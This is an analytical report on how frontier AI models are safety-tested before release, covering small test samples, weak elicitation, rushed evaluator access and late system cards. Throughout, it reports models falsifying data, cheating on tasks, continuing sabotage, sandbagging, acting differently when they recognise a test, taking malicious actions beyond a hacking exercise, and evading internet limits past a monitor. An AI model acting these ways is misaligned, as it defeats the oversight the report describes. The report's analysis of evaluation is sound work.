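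Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data labels. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17%, according to OpenAI's system card. A hundred runs were enough to detect the falsification in Sol, but at Astra's rate, a test of that size would miss it about 84% of the time. Apollo would have needed about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

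Many tests are much smaller. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, on three staged scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, leak information or let an executive die. The model did none of these in 10 runs of each scenario. Ten runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26% in that scenario. METR said it had seen only a very limited sample of the model's reasoning and drew no confident conclusions from it.

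The rule of three also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Apollo found that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, mentioned being evaluated in about half the samples. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, 10,000 runs may be no more informative than 100.

A better test may help more than a longer run of the same one. In February 2026, UK AISI spent three working days testing whether Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage, but warned in Anthropic's system card that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident of not being caught. In later tests of several models, UK AISI also measured whether they would continue a sabotage attempt that had already begun. Opus 4.6 actively continued in 3% of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7%. These results don't contradict the earlier one,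 because continuing sabotage is different from starting it. But they reveal a tendency that the earlier test did not, and a new kind of test is hard to design in three days.

### Weak elicitation

A dangerous-capability evaluation can also miss an ability that a model has but rarely shows. If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. A team with time for only 10 attempts will usually record that the model cannot do the task. For hacking, that conclusion would be badly misleading, because an attacker can often tell immediately whether an attack has worked and can keep trying until one does.

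The result also depends on the scaffold, the program that lets a model issue commands, see the results and keep track of its work. METR used two scaffolds to estimate the "time horizon" of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold and below one hour with the scaffold from Codex, OpenAI's coding product. METR could not run both on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, an evaluator who had time to try only OpenAI's scaffold would probably have reported a time horizon less than half as long.

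Checking the test itself also takes time. METR read many of the model's failed runs and found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Removing them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. The estimate for the older GPT-5 rose by about the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. But a flaw that lowers every model's score by a fifth also delays the point at which any of them crosses a fixed threshold.

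More effort does not always raise a score. METR let the model use up to 32 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Hasty scoring can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR found that the model had cheated in 14 of 385 runs, and counting those as successes would have raised the estimate to about 3 hours 50 minutes. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expect more time and access to reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers. Poor elicitation, however, only makes a model look safer than it is.

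Anthropic had this problem when it tested whether Opus 4.6 could take a harmful action so rarely that pre-release testing would miss it, yet still succeed after release. Anthropic found the model "clearly under-elicited", enough to undermine its confidence in the result, and had no replacement test ready. It was commendably frank in publishing this in the system card of a model it was releasing, but it left the question open.

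The wording of a test can have an even larger effect on behaviour. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Testers who had done only 60 runs, all with the stricter wording, would have had about a 79% chance of seeing no such actions.

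### Versions that change during testing

Testers can wait for the final model and have little time with it, or start early on a checkpoint that the company may never release. METR did some of both during its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on the 7th. On the 11th it learned that the second checkpoint was final. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected this version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report on the 14th. METR collected its main results after the bug notice, so it had only a few days for its most important measurements.

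Tests of an early checkpoint are more likely to understate than overstate the released model's capabilities, because later training usually adds skill. Behaviour can get better or worse. A company may still be tempted to assume that later training fixed any problems found early and that good early results still hold. It can only check these assumptions by testing again.

Safeguards also change late. After UK AISI found the jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the protections and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks. Transformer reported that UK AISI could not verify that the fix worked.

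Some recent evaluations handled the problem better. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual restrictions. OpenAI has maintained that its test checkpoints are nearly identical to the released models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. That may often be true, but confirming it requires testing both versions.

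### Tests that take weeks

When time is short, the easiest way for a company to save it is to drop the slowest tests. In a human trial, for example, researchers recruit people, give some of them the model, and compare how well the two groups do at laboratory work. More computing power doesn't speed up the laboratory work. Anthropic has already found that stronger models can be released before such a trial has results.

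Long agent tasks have a similar problem. METR scores most of its tasks automatically, but it also gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and scored the results by hand. It ran each project five times, three of them on an early checkpoint, and the model failed every time. Even if all five runs had used the final model, five failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 45%. METR had few tasks this long, although these came closest to testing the abilities it was worried about.

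The shortage became severe in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, the latter far beyond what the tasks could reliably measure. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

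Companies seldom list the tests they would have run with more time, so the evidence that deadlines push out slow tests is mostly indirect. The Decoder, summarising an April 2025 Financial Times report, mentions that OpenAI had run one demanding kind of misuse test, which involves training the model further, only on older and weaker models. Without such tests, the result can be unclear rather than low, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests.

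### How long outside evaluators had

Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators generally get days rather than weeks to test a model. They also distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators fully inspect the model's workings and train it further. Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. An evaluator who can see the probability of a harmful answer may need far fewer runs to estimate how often it will occur.

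OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gives testers early checkpoints, model versions with fewer safeguards where needed, and sometimes the model's reasoning. The company also reviews and approves what testers publish. METR says this review did not change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that the public should not rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

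*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, has the fullest list of testing periods. It quotes the European Union's code of practice, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. Among the recent models on the list, GPT-5 came closest to that, as METR got access four weeks before the August 2025 release and spent three of them on its evaluation. METR had about three weeks for o3 but used only simple scaffolds, and said it expected better scores with more elicitation, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

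| Model | Evaluator | Time | Access and limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | Not listed | miclchen |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Simple scaffolds; higher scores likely with more work | TechCrunch, miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Under a week | UK AISI had an early snapshot | Charnock and colleagues, miclchen |
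| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Changing checkpoints; could not rule out a break in the trend | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Not listed | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Early snapshot; could miss very rare sabotage | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | First checkpoint 12 days before release | No formal assessment | Anthropic, miclchen |
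| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint and raw reasoning; no robust capability figure | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | Near-final version, with visible reasoning for two days | OpenAI |

These periods do not show a clear trend, because the evaluators and their tasks differ and the companies gave no duration for many other models. The periods also measure different things, since a model that arrives a week before launch does not necessarily get a week of testing.

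Apollo's testing of Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a short testing period leaving a question unanswered. Apollo found nothing seriously wrong in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken a long time to develop, so Apollo gave no formal assessment and said its testing should not count as evidence either way. Seven months later, Apollo did report results for Astra, but it cited the limited testing period and the model's awareness of being tested, and said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

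METR's caveats about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max concern access as much as time. METR had no good way to rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming. It read reasoning from only 81 runs and relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not independently verified, including one that OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities. Another two weeks of the same access would have allowed more runs, but METR would still have had to rely on OpenAI's assurances about the training. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) similarly argues that black-box results from deception tests become less reliable as models learn to tell tests from real use.

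### What automated testing can make up for

In response to complaints about short testing, OpenAI says automation now does more in less time. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems in 2025, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder.

Automation largely makes it possible to detect rare failures in a short testing period. Apollo ran 10,000 trials of Astra, and 20,000 more with a different prompt, within three days. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and had an automatic monitor check the outcomes, which were more transcripts than any team of people could read in a week. The monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, 300 runs would have produced no flagged cases about 83% of the time.

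However, monitors miss some failures. One that METR used caught 79% of artificial examples of a model reasoning about deliberate underperformance. If a monitor misses about a fifth of the failures, 300 clean runs bound the true rate at roughly 1.3%, not 1%. This matters little if the misses are random, but it is serious if the monitor consistently overlooks the same kind of failure. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi worries about this, objecting that most of that model's system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little human supervision. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5, which it used in its automated audits, for favouritism towards Claude. The model scored transcripts less than 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale when told that Claude had written them. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to be a problem, but two similar models could still share a blind spot.

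Automation makes running 100 attempts nearly as easy as running 10, and it can sort through the results. METR's cheating monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, so people had to review only those, and they confirmed cheating in 14. Automation helps less with elicitation, because someone still has to notice that a task is broken or that a scaffold suits the model badly. This kind of work changed METR's estimates most.

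Changes between checkpoints are the easiest problem to solve with automation. A company with automated tests can rerun them on the final model overnight, provided that it leaves at least one night before release and someone is prepared to act on a worse result. Outside evaluators also need access to the final model, including its safeguards.

Automation mostly offers substitutes for slow tests. A company can ask a model thousands of biology questions in an afternoon, but the answers do not show whether a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help. AI agents can work on long software tasks in parallel, but each run still takes just as long, and people have to write the tasks first.

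## Reported cases of hurried testing and late safety reports

Most of what outsiders know about hurried testing comes from employees and contract testers, and most of those who have spoken worked for OpenAI. Their main accounts, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, each describe a launch schedule that rushed the safety work. None includes an allegation that OpenAI released a model that had failed a blocking evaluation, with one possible exception concerning how persuasive GPT-4o was.

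### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was the company's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework, then five months old. In July, the Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the new tests because OpenAI's leaders had already set a launch date. Its three sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees.

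OpenAI had also invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The party became the best-known detail of the story, but it is weak evidence because a company can cancel a party. It suggests that the leadership expected the model to pass. According to the Post, the employees also expected it to pass, but they were dismayed that OpenAI seemed to treat its new procedure as an afterthought.

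OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. Held said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had withheld some audio and video features to continue the safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* notes that OpenAI delayed the voice feature until the autumn for that reason.

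A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, speaking anonymously on the company's behalf, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed" and this was "just not the best way to do it". The person said the team had anticipated the problem in April and agreed a fallback plan with executives, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for several weeks and had human evaluators in different cities ready to start, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

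The fallback plan was a sensible precaution. It made a bad result much easier to act on, because executives could hold back the newest version without cancelling the event. But it also protected the launch date, since a bad result could change which model OpenAI released on 13 May without necessarily delaying the launch. The plan worked best for clear results. An odd score that needed another week of analysis was not obviously "alarming", and the people who had to interpret it were already short of time.

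In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, worked 20-hour days and lacked time to double-check their work. The first results, based on incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough to release. According to the Journal's sources, an analysis after the launch found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs and lead them into dangerous or illegal acts.

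OpenAI's published results support a milder version of this. In the GPT-4o system card, published on 8 August 2024, OpenAI graded the model medium for persuasion, only just above low, and low in the other three categories. GPT-4o's written arguments were no more persuasive than human ones overall, though they did better in three of 12 comparisons. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to release a model graded medium, so if the later analysis moved GPT-4o from low to medium, finishing that analysis before the launch would not have required a delay. The result would have blocked the release only if OpenAI had privately found a high level of risk, and the Journal did not report a grade. If the Journal's account is right, though, OpenAI released the model before it knew which grade the model deserved.

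### o3, April 2025

The Financial Times published its investigation on 10 April 2025, six days before OpenAI released o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a reposted news article, adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 and found worrying abilities only after two months. One person who was testing o3 said that testing had been more thorough when the technology "was less important", and called the change "a recipe for disaster". The sources blamed competition for the shorter testing time.

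The report's most informative detail is that testers reportedly found one danger in GPT-4 only after two months, so a one-week test would have missed it. However, they presumably spent part of that time working out what to look for, and o3's testers could start from what earlier teams had learned. OpenAI pointed to its automated tests. According to The Decoder, it also said that no agreed standard required the slower tests that involve further training, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. This is a fair answer for known dangers, but a weaker one for abilities that o3 had and GPT-4 did not, because nobody had yet written tests for them.

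The contrast between six months and a few days also overstates the change. GPT-4's testers worked with a series of early versions during those months, while some of the complaints about o3 seem to concern access to a nearly finished model. METR had about three weeks with o3, so not every tester had only days. The reports of shorter access could also be accurate if OpenAI gave different testers access at different times.

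City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, "and they're all in a rush". Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a year earlier, so his remark is informed opinion about the companies' incentives but weak evidence of how OpenAI tested o3.

OpenAI reported that o3 did not cross any of the framework's thresholds. The reported haste undermines this kind of finding most, because short tests are poor evidence that a danger is absent. That does not mean the finding was wrong. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* quotes METR's warning that capability testing before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". That warning would apply even to a test without a deadline.

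### David Robinson's resignation, October 2026

On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and was failing to take the care he thought necessary. Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), a Reuters article in The Express Tribune.

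Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). People using a model do find faults that tests missed, but the method works only while those faults are small enough to repair afterwards. Robinson cited Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who had written that rapid progress created a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson argued that if Christiano was right, there might be no second attempt.

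The disagreement affects how people respond to unclear test results. Someone who trusts iterative deployment can treat a doubtful result as a reason to release the model carefully and watch it. Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations, with several layers of protection and slow planning, and under that approach the same result would be a reason to wait. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay, he wrote that he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience of aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control.

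His examples come from development, before any launch. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI tightened its security, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down, as it was designed to do. These cases support his general complaint about care, but they don't show that a launch date changed the outcome of an evaluation. Reuters did not report that he named a launch OpenAI should have stopped.

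OpenAI replied, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). That same week, it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, which is strong evidence that OpenAI does sometimes stop launches. Robinson's complaint, though, was about the care it took with the launches that went ahead.

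### How reliable the testimony is

The press coverage makes the evidence look broader than it is. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024) and The Decoder both retold the Post's article. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), City AM and TechBriefly all retold the Financial Times article. All this coverage is based on two sets of interviews, one with three critics and the other with eight.

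Testers who thought they had enough time had little reason to contact a newspaper, so we can't infer from the eight complaints in those interviews what share of testers, or of launches, had the same trouble. Readers also can't tell how many of the eight saw the final results, or how many were repeating what a colleague had told them. The newspapers did know who their sources were and could check their positions, which makes the accounts considerably more reliable than rumour.

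Named witnesses are easier to assess than anonymous ones. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, centres on a remark by Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and resigned within days of the GPT-4o launch. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, a rival, but had made the criticism before that. William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date". He had left OpenAI in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests, so his account must describe earlier work and is useful as separate evidence of a pattern.

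Some readers dismissed Robinson's essay as financially motivated. In comments collected by the Chinese article, some people wanted departing employees to disclose how many shares they held and had sold, and others suspected the essay was publicity for OpenAI's planned stock market listing. Disclosure would be useful. But a former employee who still holds shares stands to lose money if criticism lowers their value, and saying "our culture is broken" would be unlikely to help sell them. Having enough money to speak out also doesn't make a critic wrong, and one commenter who defended Robinson observed that people without money can't afford to.

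Silence from other employees is not very reassuring either. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements so they could warn the public. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information in breach of its policies. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, replied that it mattered a great deal what the information was. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the three departures and Robinson's resignation. Even if OpenAI was right about the three, their dismissal probably made their colleagues more cautious about talking to reporters.

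The most reliable facts are those OpenAI confirmed against its own interest. Its representative agreed that the GPT-4o tests took one week, that the timing was squeezed and that the advisory group had little time. For o3, the company mostly defended the quality of its faster tests and did not claim that testers still had months. It is therefore well established that a launch date compressed safety testing at OpenAI at least once, and it probably happened again. It is much less certain that the compression ever hid or overrode a result that should have blocked a release. The reported persuasion case comes closest to showing this, but the published grade is evidence against it.

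### Late, short and missing reports

Safety reports are a second source of evidence, which does not depend on anyone's willingness to talk. The table lists some prominent delays in publishing them, based on the dates on the companies' announcements and documents.

| Model or product | Public release | First safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
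| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |

Google explained the missing report for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental. It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. But within days, anyone with a free account could use the model in the Gemini app. The first model card was six pages long and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. In a longer technical report that June, Google disclosed that the model had reached an early-warning level for one of its hacking thresholds. Reaching that level did not require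 Google to stop the release, but outsiders would have wanted to see the result in March, when the model was released.

OpenAI said it did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". Heidecke later added that the model offered no new ways of interacting and was no more intelligent than o3. This reasoning is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, since a weaker model is unlikely to cross a threshold that a stronger one did not. It is less convincing for alignment, because a weaker model can still behave worse. OpenAI also decided which of its own models counted as frontier models.

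xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without any safety report. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised this publicly. Both worked for competitors, but the missing document was a matter of fact. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had in fact run dangerous-capability evaluations. It published results six weeks after the launch. Outsiders had been right that there was no report, but those who concluded that there had been no tests were apparently wrong.

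A late report is weak evidence of late testing. Staff may finish the tests on time and then take weeks to write up the results, particularly if they are already preparing the next launch. Or the company may still be running tests when the model goes on sale. Readers can't tell which happened unless the report gives a date for each result.

Even a thorough report can't show that a bad result would have stopped the launch. Suppose one company was ready to delay its model by a month if the tests went badly, while another had decided to release its model regardless of the results. If both models do well, the two companies can truthfully publish the same report, with the same scores and statement that the model stayed below the threshold, so readers can't tell which kind of company wrote it. The difference would appear only after a bad result, and a company that cancels a model often publishes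 no system card for it. As a result, almost all published system cards describe models that their developers approved for release.

Publishing a safety report late makes this worse. Its writers already know that the model is on sale, and a finding that the company should have waited would embarrass it and might expose it to lawsuits. Even honest writers may describe an unclear result more gently than they would have before the release decision. A system card is the company's own account of whether it followed its policies. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, told the Post that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed".

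The timing of safety reports has improved since 2025. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report no later than the day they release a new model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long reports at launch, which at least proves that the results in them existed by then. But the law does not require developers to publish the report before they decide to release the model, or give outsiders time to object. Robinson's resignation is also a reason not to equate punctual reports with careful releases, since he had overseen a dozen of them.

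### Evidence about other companies

The reported case closest to an overruled blocking result happened at Google, before it had a safety framework. In April 2023, the New York Times reported that two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch of Bard, Google's first answer to ChatGPT, because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the Times' sources, Jen Gennai, who ran the group responsible for these reviews, removed their recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the dangers. Gennai said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks to the document. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should launch.

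By Gennai's account, calling Bard an experiment turned the review into a tracking evaluation, in which reviewers could list risks but their view on the launch did not count. Two years later, Google used nearly the same word to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card. The harms that worried Bard's reviewers were less extreme than those in the later frameworks, and Google's procedures have changed a great deal since 2023. Bard is still one of the few reported cases in which reviewers are said to have recommended against a launch and the company launched anyway.

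There is less evidence about Meta. The model card it published with Llama 4 in April 2025 described testing whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks, but gave no scores. The following month, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the risk reviews for changes to its products, which would let its teams release them faster. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complicated ones. Those reviews cover features in apps such as Instagram, so they are only indirect evidence of how Meta tests its most capable models. At xAI, a former employee told The Verge in early 2026 that safety was a dead organisation within the company. That criticism is broader than a complaint about haste, and it includes no example of a test shortened by a deadline.

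Departing staff have publicly criticized Anthropic too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not describe a particular launch. No newspaper investigation comparable to those of GPT-4o and o3 has described rushed testing at Anthropic. The company may hurry less, or its employees may be more loyal or discreet. Much of the unflattering evidence about its testing comes from Anthropic itself, including its admissions of a late round of evaluations and of weak elicitation for Claude Opus 4.6.

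OpenAI appears most often in these reports, partly because its staff spoke about its testing and reporters have followed it most closely. The time outside evaluators had to test each company's models is a fairer comparison, because it doesn't depend on leaks. OpenAI does not stand out by that measure, since some of the shortest testing periods were for Anthropic's models.

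## Deciding what an unclear result means

Even with plenty of time, testers often get a result too close to the threshold to show whether the model has crossed it, and someone has to decide. A company can settle in advance how it will treat such results. If it doesn't, the people who decide will usually know the launch date and what a delay would cost.

### Two rules for the same result

A company using a rule-out standard treats a threshold as crossed unless the evidence shows that the model is below it. The opposite rule is to treat the threshold as crossed only if the evidence shows that the model is above it.

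Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate, and a model solves 23 of 50 tasks, or 46%. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 60%, so the true rate could be above or below the threshold. A company using the rule-out standard therefore holds the model back, while one using the opposite rule releases it.

| Tasks | Score | 95% interval | Block unless ruled out | Block only if shown |
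|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% | 32% to 60% | Block | Release |
| 50 | 54% | 40% to 68% | Block | Release |
| 1,000 | 46% | 43% to 49% | Release | Release |
| 1,000 | 54% | 51% to 57% | Block | Block |

With 50 tasks, the outcome depends on the company's rule and is the same whether the model scored 46% or 54%. With 1,000 tasks, the outcome depends on the score, because both rules give the same answer.

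A company in a hurry runs fewer tests and gets a wider interval, which makes release harder under the rule-out standard. The company therefore has a reason to keep testing. At a score of 46%, it would need about 600 tasks for the interval to exclude 50%. Under the opposite rule, running fewer tests makes release easier.

The rule-out standard does hold back many harmless models. A model with a true success rate of 40% has to score 36% or less on the 50 tasks to be cleared, and it will score higher about two times in three. The opposite rule clears many dangerous models, and would catch one with a true rate of 55% only about one time in eight. For severe dangers, clearing a dangerous model is usually much worse than holding back a harmless one, since a company can recover from a few lost weeks. NASA's managers wrongly applied the opposite rule before the Challenger launch in 1986, when they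 in effect asked engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

The interval also accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't show whether the tasks measure the danger at all, which is what most of the real disputes have been about.

### Precautionary ratings in 2025

Anthropic applied the rule-out standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had ruled out that any earlier model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help. Under the policy it already had in place, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, so it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

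OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology, which it described as a precautionary approach. The threshold was already in OpenAI's framework. The company also had some warning. According to METR's comparison of safety policies, it had described earlier models such as deep research as "on the cusp" of giving novices this kind of help.

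Both companies leaned toward caution, but neither reported having to delay its launch. They had suitable safeguards ready, and Anthropic had narrowed its security requirement eight days before the release. A precautionary rating is fairly easy to adopt in those circumstances but much harder when the required safeguards don't exist yet. The cases from 2026 are more mixed.

### The staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6

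Most of Anthropic's dangerous-capability evaluations are what it calls rule-out evaluations. If a model scores below a set mark, Anthropic concludes that it lacks the ability in question, while a higher score means only that the test can no longer rule the ability out. This is logical, because passing a test easy enough for failure to be conclusive usually doesn't prove much. But it means a high score has no fixed consequence. A company that strictly followed a rule-out standard would treat the threshold as crossed once it ran out of tests that the model failed.

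Anthropic had nearly reached that point with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The threshold in question was the one for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's whole job. Anthropic reported that the model had passed the marks on most of its automated tests:

- On a suite of small research projects, it scored 0.612 against a mark of 0.6.
- It made the training code for a small language model run 34 times as fast, against a mark of four.
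- It sped up another piece of code 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, beyond the 300-fold gain that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. With the standard scaffold, its best was 190-fold.

The model still fell short on a few tests, including the harder part of a compiler-writing task. Anthropic called most of the tests saturated, meaning the model scored too high for them to be informative, and said it would probably stop using them.

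thezvi objects that if a model aces every test for an ability, a company should either presume that the model has the ability or admit that it needed better tests. The second option fits this case better. A model can do well on tasks that take an expert a day and still be unable to do a researcher's job for months. But Anthropic's tests had run out before it had harder ones to replace them.

Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher in their area within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the last two answers and found that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection,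 was more pessimistic about the model. It reported the final result as 0 of 16.

Anthropic had good reason to check the five respondents who gave worrying answers, because several had contradicted themselves, for instance by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. But it did not report checking the other eleven answers, and following up only the worrying ones could lower their count but not raise it. If one in five respondents had misread the question, whatever they answered, about two of the reassuring answers would also have been mistaken, and nobody would have found out.

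Anthropic also had not decided in advance how many worrying answers would be too many. It said only that it would expect a model over the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all areas of its work. Reasonable people could disagree about whether five of 16 is many, and Anthropic had to decide after seeing the answers.

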